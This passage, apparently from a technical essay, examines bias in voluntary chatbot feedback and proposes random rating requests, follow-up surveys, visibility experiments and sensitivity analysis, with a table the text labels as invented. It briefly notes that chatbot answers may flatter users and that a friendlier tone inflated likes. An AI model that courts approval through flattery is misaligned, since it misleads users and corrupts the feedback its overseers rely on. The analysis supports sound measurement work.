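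These tests were easier than real logs in two ways. First, the researchers hid positive labels at random, so every liked answer had the same chance of keeping its label. On a real service, users would copy a useful script far more often than a pleasant remark, and the method is meant to handle that difference. Second, the tests that varied the reaction rate went no lower than 10% of liked answers. On Meta's chatbot, even if users liked only half of all messages, they would give a heart to just 0.2% of those.

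In *CausalRM*, also from 2026, Wang, Pan and colleagues present a related method based on the observation that people mostly react to answers they feel strongly about. It applies IPW to the recorded feedback and corrects for mistaken clicks. They report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix, a safety test, and 32.7% on HarmBench. The weights can correct for strong feelings that the answer's text predicts, but not for differences between readers of the same answer.

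### Asking at random

A chatbot company could cheaply collect better data about the silent users by asking for ratings on randomly chosen answers. If it asked about one answer in 1,000, a typical Cider Chat user in the study, with 97 prompts in nine weeks, would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one request. Random timing would also prevent ratings from clustering at goodbyes, as hearts do. The request should appear with the answer, before the user can leave.

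People can ignore the request, however. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* describes an early example.

That 2017 paper concerns a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa that asked every user for a score at the end of the conversation, though users could avoid the question by closing the application. The researchers trained a reward model on 4,340 scored conversations. They warned that leaving out conversations without scores caused "a significant bias", because users who gave no score had probably found the system very poor or lacking a function they expected.

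The share of people who answer when asked is therefore what matters. If 30% answer and 80% of them are satisfied, the worst-case bounds on overall satisfaction are 24% and 94%. If 90% answer and the same proportion are satisfied, the bounds are 72% and 82%. A thousand random requests for feedback with a 90% response rate would give a better estimate of overall satisfaction than millions of voluntary thumbs.

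The company could also follow up with people who didn't rate. In the example with 880 ratings, 99,120 answers have no rating. Of these, 70% satisfied their readers under one explanation and 50% under the other. About 60 replies from a random sample of these readers would usually be enough to tell which explanation is right, if nearly everyone in the sample replied. The company might have to pay people or send reminders to get such a high response rate. Asking a day later would also show whether users still value an answer that flattered them, although some will have forgotten it.

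A few hundred such replies are too few to train a reward model, but they can show how far off the more plentiful voluntary ratings are. In the Yahoo! R3 dataset, ratings of randomly chosen songs served the same purpose.

### Making the request harder to ignore

Another approach is to vary at random how visible the request is. Since chance decides who sees which version, satisfaction with the answers should be the same in every group, and differences in the ratings must come from who responds. These invented figures show what a company might find:

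| Request | Share who rate | Positive ratings | Positive among the people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small icons | 0.88% | 32% | – |
| Question below the answer | 10% | 60% | 63% |
| Question that covers the screen | 40% | 66% | 68% |

The last column assumes that anyone who responds to a weaker request would also respond to a stronger one. The people who need more prompting are more satisfied here, which suggests that the small icons attract mainly complaints. The 60% who never rate might be more satisfied still, but the company would have to assume this. Without that assumption, the company can only use the largest group of raters to place overall satisfaction between 26% and 86%, a range that includes both 50% and 70%.

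This experiment can also be inconclusive. If a more visible request doubles the rating rates of both satisfied and dissatisfied users, the ratings remain 32% positive and both explanations remain possible. A request that covers the screen may also annoy people into giving worse ratings, in which case the groups' ratings are no longer comparable.

*USM* (2024) describes a way to correct surveys inside a recommendation feed by using a second program to predict who will submit an answer. The corrected program did better than the uncorrected one among users who were reluctant to answer. This is encouraging, but the test could only use the answers those users did submit.

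### Testing how much a conclusion depends on who clicks

A company that has only voluntary ratings can still work out how its conclusions would change under different assumptions, which is called sensitivity analysis. Frauen and colleagues recommend it, along with bounds, when the usual assumptions about preference data fail. For thumbs, it needs just one assumed number, $k$, which is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied ones. With $U$ thumbs up and $D$ thumbs down, satisfaction is

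$$s = \frac{kU}{kU + D}$$

For the 280 thumbs up and 600 thumbs down, this gives:

| Dissatisfied users' rating rate, relative to satisfied users' | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 19% |
| Equal | 32% |
| Twice as high | 48% |
| 5 times as high | 70% |
| 10 times as high | 82% |

The same method shows how fragile a comparison between two models is. Suppose model A has the ratings above, and model B gets 320 thumbs up and 560 thumbs down on another 100,000 answers. If $k$ is the same for both models, B is better whatever the value of $k$. But the two models are tied if B's satisfied users are 22% more likely to click than A's and dissatisfied users of both models are equally likely to click. A friendlier tone might cause a difference that large, since Meta's aggressive version raised hearts by 28%. The company could check by following up with a random sample of each model's users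 who left no rating.
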